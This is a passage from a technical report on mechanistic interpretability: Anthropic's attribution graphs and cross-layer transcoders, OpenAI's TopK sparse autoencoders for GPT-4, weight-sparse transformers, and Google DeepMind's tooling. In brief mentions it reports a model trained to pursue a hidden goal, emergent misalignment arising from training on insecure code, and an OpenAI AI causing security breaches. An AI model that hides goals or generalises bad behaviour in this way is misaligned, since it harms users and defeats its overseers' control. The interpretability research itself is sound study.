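ŷₖ = D₁→ₖa₁ + D₂→ₖa₂ + … + Dₖ→ₖaₖ

Here aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, Eₖ is that layer's encoder, and Dⱼ→ₖ holds the directions that layer j's features add to the output at layer k. JumpReLU gives zero for any value below a threshold and leaves larger values alone. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₖ and yₖ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each feature of

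λ tanh(c × length × strength)

where the length is that of all the feature's output directions joined together, and c, like λ, is a number the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off, so training gains little by understating a feature that is already strong. On Sonnet, a tanh penalty had made features harder to interpret. Combined with JumpReLU, it did modestly better than the alternatives on accuracy and sparsity, and the team adopted it.

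Researchers let features span layers because models often amplify the same information at several layers. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so later layers can use a piece of information only if the model keeps amplifying it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification produces another feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer.

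That convenience requires many weights. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP blocks. A feature in the first can have 17 output directions and a feature in the last has one, so the average is nine. With the encoder row, that makes an average of ten lists of weights per feature, compared with two in an ordinary transcoder. Training also needs activations from every layer. The team again divided the features between accelerator cards. Each card did the same amount of calculation as for ordinary transcoders, but the traffic between cards was multiplied by the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advised anyone repeating the work to spend more time optimising the network between cards.

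Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for the research model and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku, counting all layers. The largest runs used about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens, respectively. For outsiders, they estimated the compute needed to train dictionaries on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. Training two million features on the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours, or nine days, on one H100, a high-end GPU. Training five million on the 9-billion-parameter model would take 3,844 hours, or more than five months.

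### The replacement model

The team built what it calls a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues then measured how often this model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the two matched 50% of the time. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, 50% is low for a model meant to substitute for another. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and accumulate. Haiku's dictionary was less accurate than the 18-layer model's, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5%. It also had more features active per token, 235 compared with 88.

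So for each prompt they studied, the researchers built a corrected copy, called the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they measured the error eₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ and added it back as a constant. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activations. Both kept their values from the original model's run on the prompt.

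The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, however bad the transcoder is. Ameisen and colleagues compared it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. On this one prompt, the corrections make the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

### Building and pruning the graph

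An attribution graph is a drawing of those sums. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the value

(strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the weight adds up every direct route between them, including routes through attention from one token to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" gets input from a Texas feature of strength 3 with weight 0.5, from a capital-city feature of strength 2 with weight 0.4, and 0.1 from an error term. The edges are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 2.4. If the threshold is 1, the feature activates at 2.4, and Texas supplied about 63% of that.

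About a hundred features are active on each token, so even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The team's software removes most of them in three steps:

1. It ignores the signs of the edges and scales those entering each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting table A.
2. It adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes, B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
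3. It ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. Then it thins out the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98%.

If the "Austin" feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the output "Austin", and Texas supplies 0.6 of that feature's input, then Texas has an influence of 0.3 on the output through the feature. A direct edge of 0.2 from Texas to the output would raise its total influence to 0.5.

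Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, and a smaller graph accounts for less of its nodes' input. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes. About 70% of the important nodes' input came from other nodes in the graph, and the rest came from errors or from nodes that the software had removed. Raising the 70% to 87% required 236 nodes.

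In the last step, researchers read the texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and manually group features with the same role into a "supernode". In a prompt containing the word "Digital", for example, three features responded to different uses of that word, but only its first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. The team tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method was good enough.

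Larger dictionaries made this worse. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the smallest dictionary, one "during" feature was active on six of the prompts, while in the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. As on Sonnet, the larger dictionaries divided concepts more finely, and here a person had to group the related features back together.

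### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with the Dallas prompt, which Haiku completes with "Austin" at 98% probability. In one branch of the graph, features for Dallas, helped by features for the word "state", activate a group of features about Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capital cities in general. The Texas and capital-naming groups raise the probability of "Austin" both directly and through a group of features that promote that word in particular. A direct edge from Dallas to the "Austin" group also provides a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

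All of this describes the local replacement model, so the team tested whether Haiku works the same way by changing features in Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, and pushed each group to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features brought the Texas features down to zero and left the capital-naming features nearly unchanged. Haiku then answered "Albany" (34%) or "Sacramento" (33%), as if it were still naming a state capital without information about which state. When the team suppressed the capital-naming features instead, Haiku stopped naming capitals.

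The more convincing test replaced one state with another. The team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which California features were active. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. They repeated this with other places:

| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Haiku's top answer |
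|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

These results are hard to explain unless Haiku uses the Texas features to find the capital. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento". But the interventions for places that are not US states had to be four times as strong, and Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit.

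Some agreements between a graph and an experiment are stronger evidence than others. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to lower B, because the edge and the experiment use the same weights and, in the methods paper, the same frozen attention. Effects further downstream are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in Haiku's answers. The team also usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the experiment somewhat more likely to succeed.

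### Findings the team did not expect

The Dallas result confirmed what most people would have guessed, and earlier researchers had already found evidence of two-step recall in language models. The poetry result was more surprising. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The team had expected it to pick the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Injecting a feature for "green" made "green" a likely last word, but only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

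Ameisen and colleagues could check their feature labels on addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, Haiku used one set of features for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer, and combined them to get 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in the first number changed the answer to 98, whose last digit matches 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 in the second number should have given 92, to match 6 + 6, but it gave 91, so they warned against reading too much into these results.

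They also found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on example texts alone. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" was actually specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most domains have no complete list of cases to check against, so labels for something like refusal are probably less reliable.

### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they acknowledged that this was an impression, not a measurement. They presented only successes, and thought that even these captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. When a graph worked, a trained reader could often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it.

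Many failures come from the frozen attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt" again, a model will predict "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model came to attend to it, which is the interesting question. Researchers had explained this behaviour in small models years before, and Ameisen and colleagues admitted that their method could count as a step backwards here. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified that date as correct.

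Sometimes error terms hide the mechanism. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled letters, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. In other cases the explanation depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for famous names suppress them. A graph of active features omits the suppressed ones unless a researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

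In a more systematic test over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly each graph connected two features with how much removing the first feature changed the second. The rank correlation was a decent 0.72. But when they disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later and then diverged more with every layer. Larger dictionaries did not help, and the sizes of the effects diverged further.

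### Who did the work

The two papers have the same 27 authors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 26, at least 14 of whom also worked on the circuit tracing papers. *Circuit Tracing* lists eight core contributors: Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Turner, Brian Chen, Craig Citro and Joshua Batson, who is the contact for both papers. The same eight headed the work on Haiku, with Lindsey as lead contributor.

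The contribution statements have a separate heading for the interactive graph interface, alongside those for methodology, infrastructure and tooling, case studies, writing, and support and leadership. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs "not particularly useful" without a good way to explore them, and called the interface one of their most important contributions beyond earlier work.

The two core contributors of 2024, Templeton and Conerly, had mostly built training and data systems. Both co-wrote the 2025 papers, but not as core contributors. Of the eight core contributors to those papers, Chen, Pearce, Turner and Lindsey had worked mainly on displaying, analysing or steering Sonnet's features. The project's focus seems to have moved from training a dictionary to interpreting one, although people can change roles and the papers may define "core contributor" differently. The project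 still needed large systems, and other departments again trained the models and supported the computing cluster.

### How much of the method was new

There is a good case that Burget's complaint about the Sonnet paper, that it was impressive engineering with few new concepts, also applies to circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs use essentially the same core logic as earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues, who had also traced circuits through transcoders on single prompts. Freezing attention was already a standard technique. Even the account of addition largely matches that of Nikankin and others, who had previously described it as a "bag of heuristics".

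Ameisen and colleagues claim four differences from the earlier transcoder work: features that span layers, a pruning rule that considers the whole graph, error terms, and better visualisation. The visualisation is engineering, but whether anyone can use the results depends on it. Error terms had appeared in circuit research before, and the pruning rule is a useful but modest change.

The case for the cross-layer transcoder is stronger. When Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of a graph's influence ran through features rather than error terms, switching to cross-layer features brought the biggest improvement, while adding more features brought diminishing returns. For one prompt, the share of influence from prompt to answer that passed only through features was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. Part of that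 gap comes from the cross-layer transcoder's extra weights. With equal training compute, it was better on some measures and about the same on others.

Cross-layer transcoders also introduced a new kind of error, because their features can skip steps that the original model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder gave the right outputs but represented a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, since representing fewer steps requires fewer active features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the two kinds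 of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

In the Dallas graph, the swapping experiment gives good support for the Texas step but not for the shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could create that sort of edge by merging two steps into one.

So the engineering description fits most parts of the method, with one substantial exception, but it fits the remaining problems badly. A bigger cluster would reduce the error terms, but it would not explain attention, find the features that matter because they are inactive, or make the transcoder compute its outputs by the same steps as the model. Lindsey and colleagues called the method a "stepping stone" and doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term way to describe a model. Anthropic's team nevertheless later used these tools in safety audits, and one of the case studies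 had already examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal.

### Tools for outsiders

Haiku's weights are secret, so researchers outside Anthropic could not apply the method to it, but they could try it on open models. Goodfire set out to replicate it on a simple mechanism. On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for generating attribution graphs. Participants in its fellowship programme for outside researchers led the project with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of language models.

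Given a model and a set of trained transcoders, the *circuit-tracer* library computes the graph, displays it for labelling and grouping, and lets the user set features to new values to test a hypothesis. On Neuronpedia, people can do this in a browser without writing code. This removes most of the engineering for a student who wants to study a small model, but someone still has to train the transcoders. The published interface also lacks several analysis tools that Anthropic's researchers used internally for rapid exploration.

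In August 2025 Neuronpedia published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint study by 18 authors from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs and discussed its place among other interpretability methods. Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Goodfire's Tom McGrath wrote the overview of those methods. Participation was unusually broad for work that had begun inside one company, and researchers from competing labs worked on the same code. Neuronpedia also announced resources that included a version of the library that supports cross-layer transcoders, ready-made ones for small Llama and Gemma models, and a two-part video course called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies".

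## OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, and what followed

In June 2024, a month after Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI published one for GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features, which OpenAI calls latents, on 40 billion tokens. About 15 million of the features were live, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which had twice as many features in total.

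The team took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because it wanted a layer late enough to hold many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. It fed GPT-4 text in pieces of only 64 tokens, which it acknowledged might be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour.

Four of the nine authors did most of the research. Leo Gao, the primary contributor, wrote the training code, the GPU software and the data processing, designed one of the evaluation measures and ran most of the scaling experiments. Tom Dupré la Tour trained the autoencoders used for comparison and studied shrinkage. Henk Tillman worked on automatic explanations and on collecting activations. Jeffrey Wu studied the effects of removing features, wrote the feature browser and managed the other three. Gabriel Goh suggested the paper's central technique,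 and Rajan Troll and Alec Radford advised. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the larger team that included the project.

Anthropic credited at least ten people with work on the systems behind the Sonnet dictionaries, while at OpenAI one person built most of the training system and ran most of the experiments on it. Neither count includes the people who trained the language models and kept the clusters running.

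### Fixing the number of active features

With a sparsity penalty, researchers find out only after training how many features are active on an average token. If the number is too high, they have to raise λ and train again. The penalty also causes shrinkage.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used TopK, a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed for autoencoders in 2013. The encoder computes a strength for every feature as before, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

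f = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder is unchanged, and the loss is only the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖².

The researchers choose k, so they know the number of active features before training starts. In the earlier example with three directions and the activation (2, 0.1), the encoder gave strengths of 2, −0.91 and −1.09. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the 2, and the loss is the squared error, 0.01. Lowering the strength to 1.95 reduced the loss under the penalty, but here it raises the loss to 0.0125, so training doesn't push the autoencoder to understate the strength.

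The team checked this on GPT-2 small, an older open model, by keeping the same features active in each autoencoder and adjusting their strengths to give the best reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in the ordinary autoencoders but not in the TopK ones. The adjustment closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two types, so TopK must also have been selecting better features.

TopK gives every token exactly k features, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably wasteful and that fixing only the average would be better. An autoencoder trained with TopK also adapts to its particular k, and reconstructs badly if someone later allows many more active features. Training on two values of k at once largely solved this second problem, but made reconstruction slightly less accurate.

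Other groups adopted the technique. *Llama Scope* (2024), which extracted millions of features from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, used it four months later. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, still uses it to avoid shrinkage.

### Keeping features alive

TopK does not by itself prevent dead features. In one test on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of features died when the team took no steps to prevent it.

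The team's main remedy was an auxiliary loss. At each training step, the software computes what the reconstruction missed, e = x − x̂. It takes the strongest of the dead features, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a prediction ê of that error. The full loss is then

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

The second term, an auxiliary loss, trains dead features to represent what the live ones miss, until some become useful enough to reach the top k. Anthropic's resampling in 2023 had a similar aim but happened at only four points in a training run. The auxiliary loss applies throughout training and increases the compute needed by about 10%.

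The team also initialized each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that a feature at first responds to the same direction it writes. With both changes, 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, whereas Anthropic had found 65% dead using the same ten-million-token test. The models and sizes differ, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

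### Making the training affordable

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's width. If it were 12,288, like GPT-3's, the autoencoder would have about 400 billion weights. The team split it into 512 shards, which at that width would hold less than a billion weights each. TopK makes sharding harder than it was for Anthropic, because the k strongest features could be in any shard. Selecting them requires the shards to exchange candidates, and the team capped the number each shard could send.

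Most of the arithmetic in a plain implementation is multiplication by zero. If 100 features out of 16 million are active, the decoder needs only 100 directions, but an ordinary GPU routine multiplies all 16 million by their strengths and adds them up. Gao wrote kernels, small programs that run directly on the GPU, to skip the zeros in both the reconstruction and the corrections that follow. Only the encoder's forward pass still requires the full computation, because the software must compute every strength to find the largest. In theory, skipping the zeros reduces the total computation by up to a factor of six.

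Large batches also helped, because they let more GPUs work on each step. The team used 131,072 tokens per batch, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work. At that size, training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps. A naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest scale, and Gao and colleagues wrote that their biggest runs would not have been feasible without these improvements. Even so, they did not have enough computing power to train the 16-million-feature autoencoder until it stopped improving.

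### What more features buy

Anthropic had fitted scaling laws to a loss that mixed accuracy with sparsity. TopK let OpenAI hold sparsity fixed and measure accuracy alone. Gao and colleagues found, as Anthropic had, that the lowest error for a given amount of computing follows a power law. But they called this way of choosing the training length "arguably unprincipled", because people want an autoencoder for its features and not for its reconstructions. They therefore also trained smaller autoencoders to convergence. With n features, k of them active, the error on GPT-4 was approximately

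L(n, k) = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^−0.085

An error of 1 is what you would get by always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it is a floor that no number of features removes. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Features | Error with k = 32 | Error with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
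| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Going from 1 million features to 16 million removes about a sixth of the error. The last two rows extrapolate the trend far beyond anything the team trained and are not forecasts.

The floor surprised the team, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything. They did not claim to understand it fully, but guessed that activations include some components with little or no structure, which a dictionary learns very slowly. In support of this, when they trained autoencoders on random noise, the error fell much more slowly with size than it did on GPT-2's activations. If the guess is right, part of what an SAE misses may not consist of features at all.

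On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so ten times as many features needed about 4.5 times as much text. Anthropic's researchers had assumed that the text would have to grow in proportion to the dictionary. Gao and colleagues warned that their trend must break eventually, because otherwise the amount of training text per feature would approach zero. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that adding features reduces the error more slowly for larger models.

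### Judging the features

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error without being useful. With unlimited features and k = 1, it could give every possible activation its own feature, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed several other measures of quality.

The best-known test replaces GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Earlier papers had reported this on a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero. The 16-million-feature autoencoder scored 98.2% on that scale, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team instead estimated how much computing it would take to pretrain a language model that predicts text as badly as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions in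 place, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

Passing one layer of GPT-4 through the dictionary lowers the model's performance as much as cutting its training compute by 90% would. That is a severe loss for anyone who wants to explain what makes GPT-4 better than its predecessors, because the explanation might lie in what the dictionary leaves out.

Another measure tests whether the dictionary contains features that people would expect. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a language or the sentiment of a review, the team looked for the single feature that did best. TopK autoencoders beat ordinary ones, and both beat single entries of the residual stream by a wide margin on GPT-2 small. On GPT-4 the scores improved during training, although training did not use the tasks. The measure takes little compute, but it is noisy and depends on researchers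 knowing which concepts a model ought to have.

A third problem is that a description can fit the examples and still be too broad. One feature in earlier work responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" has high recall, the share of real activations it predicts, because it covers all these cases. But its precision is poor because it also predicts activations on every other "stop". Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a program that describes features with short token patterns containing wildcards. These descriptions were better overall for TopK features than for ordinary ones. But the program can't describe anything more abstract than a pattern of tokens, and the team suspected that more abstract features were common in GPT-4.

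The last measure is how widely removing one feature changes the model's output. In GPT-2 small, removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible output tokens, compared with 60% for removing an entry of the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all of these measures, but no single k was best for all of them. Having more active features made token-pattern descriptions worse but improved classification scores and narrowed the effects of removing features. Most features in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, while a large fraction of random activations in GPT-4 were still not specific enough to one concept. The team released its code, its GPT-2 autoencoders and a browser for the GPT-4 dictionary, and left practical applications mostly to later work.

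### The end of the Superalignment team

Gao and his co-authors belonged to the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike and Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, before the paper came out. In the acknowledgments, Gao and his co-authors thank Leike and Sutskever for creating the environment that made the work possible, and David Farhi for supporting it "after their departure".

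There is only weak evidence that the dissolution ended OpenAI's effort to scale dictionary learning. Gao and colleagues said their largest autoencoder fell short of convergence because compute was limited, and did not connect this to the reorganisation. Gao's next big project moved away from SAEs, and none of the other eight authors worked on it. But the 2024 contribution statement already credits him with "some early explorations into circuit sparsity", the subject of that later project, so his interest in it predates the paper's release. Losing two such senior leaders could well have left the group with fewer staff or less computing time, but that is a guess.

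### Features for emergent misalignment

OpenAI was still using SAEs in 2025, when its researchers used SAE features to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. A study by Owain Evans and others had prompted the work. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different ‘personas’*, the researchers came across features that seemed to play a large role in controlling the model's behaviour. Some corresponded to sarcasm in its answers. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, compared the features to brain activity that goes with a mood.

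Tejal Patwardhan, who works on evaluations at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that steering these features could make the model more aligned. The research is closer to the practical use that Stephen Casper had demanded of Anthropic than the demonstration in which a model identified itself as a bridge, because the researchers began with a safety problem and used the dictionary to investigate it. It doesn't meet his full standard, which also required a comparison with established methods. Patwardhan is a colleague of the researchers, and this enthusiasm doesn't show whether the dictionary was the best tool.

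### Building a model that is easier to read

Dictionary learning searches for a simpler description of a trained model. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried making the model itself simpler in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They objected that circuits built from learned features may reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as what the model does. The error terms and frozen attention in Anthropic's attribution graphs are examples of what such abstractions can hide.

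They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, the software kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

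To measure the benefit, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still perform it with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the few parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

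One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Unlike an attribution graph, it explains why the model attends to the right token.

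The team inferred from a circuit for closing nested lists that the model judged nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Longer lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the circuit led the researchers to a failure they might not otherwise have looked for.

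Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Training still computes corrections for the weights that are zero, so a model with 10 million nonzero weights, one in a thousand of its total, takes about as much memory to train as a dense model with 10 billion weights. The team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It examined only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day.

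*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the idea to single weights. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, including one of OpenAI's, far more than in dense models.

None of this explains GPT-4, which is dense. For existing models, Gao and colleagues proposed training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's own activations. The method thus includes dictionary learning, but also requires the features to connect to each other through few weights. The team described its results with bridges as preliminary.

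### The talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were investigating how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with the interpretability startup Goodfire. The Information reported the talks in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors. Goodfire had raised money in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), so the $5 billion or more that OpenAI considered paying was at least four times that valuation.

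Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) covers his argument that neurons are less tangled than they look.

OpenAI did not buy Goodfire. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good by declining. The two companies are working together instead. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine OpenAI's models from within. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.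 They will report chiefly to OpenAI's researchers but also plan to publish some findings.

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz wrote on 28 November that he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability, but he thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

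## Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases

Google DeepMind trained hundreds of dictionaries on Google's open Gemma models and published them under the name Gemma Scope. They are smaller than the largest dictionaries from Anthropic and OpenAI, but outside researchers can experiment with their features. Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest dictionaries on commercial models whose weights they keep secret, so outside researchers could only look at the features.

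### The team in 2024

In April 2024 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published a progress update, inspired by Anthropic's monthly ones. The team's two main goals at the time were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, ran the team. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had ended up running it "by accident". He had joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but took over when the team's lead stepped down a few months later.

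The team was part of a larger group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, listed interpretability as one of the group's three big bets and reported that the group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked about the group's size, Google DeepMind answered that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one draws the boundaries, but that range covers much more than interpretability. The credits for Gemma Scope are a better clue to the interpretability team's size. Google DeepMind (2024) credited eight people and named Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan as advisers. If those eight were most of the team, it was smaller than Anthropic's, which had 18 people that May.

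The experiments in the April update were small. In one, Arthur Conmy and Nanda studied a steering vector that other researchers had made by subtracting GPT-2 XL's activations on the word "Calm" from those on "Anger". The strongest SAE feature on "Anger" represented anger, and adding that feature alone worked better than adding the whole vector. For a wedding vector, however, a few hand-picked features steered the model much less well than the original vector. The team also tried "ghost grads", one of Anthropic's remedies for dead features. It performed worse than the older resampling method until the team scaled it by the proportion of features that were dead.

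### Reading and editing activations in JAX

In the update, János Kramár also described the software the team had built to access a model's internals. It is built on JAX, a Google library for numerical computing that DeepMind's researchers use.

The simplest method is to give every intermediate value that a researcher might want a named tag, so that other code can collect or replace it. The team added a mask so that a researcher could set the MLP output to zero at the seventeenth token without changing the other tokens. This covers most everyday experiments, but it is awkward when one change affects the next. For example, replacing the activation at every layer with an SAE's reconstruction takes about 40 runs in a 40-layer model, because each replacement changes the activation at the next layer and the researcher has to run the model again to get the new value.

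Kramár's solution used greenlets, a Python tool that lets one part of a program pause and hand control to another. The model runs until it reaches a tagged value, then pauses and passes the value to the researcher's code, which can change it before the model continues. All 40 replacements fit in one run, and the researcher can write them as an ordinary loop.

The model code also belonged to other people, who kept changing it, so a private copy with the tags added would soon have been out of date. The team instead kept a list of small edits, each pairing a piece of the original code with its replacement, and applied them when the program loaded. The software matched code by its structure rather than its exact text, so a new comment or a change in spacing did not break an edit.

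JAX also compiles a program before running it, and often has to compile again when a researcher tries a prompt of a different length or asks for different activations. Compilation is faster if the program loops over the model's identical layers. But with the loop, asking for one layer's activations made the program store every layer's, which could exhaust the memory. Kramár added a condition that saves only the layers the researcher requested. In preliminary tests on medium-sized models, this version compiled several times faster than one with the layers written out one by one, and ran at about the same speed.

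The team released the software in July 2024 as a library called Mishax. It plays much the same role as Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon.

### JumpReLU

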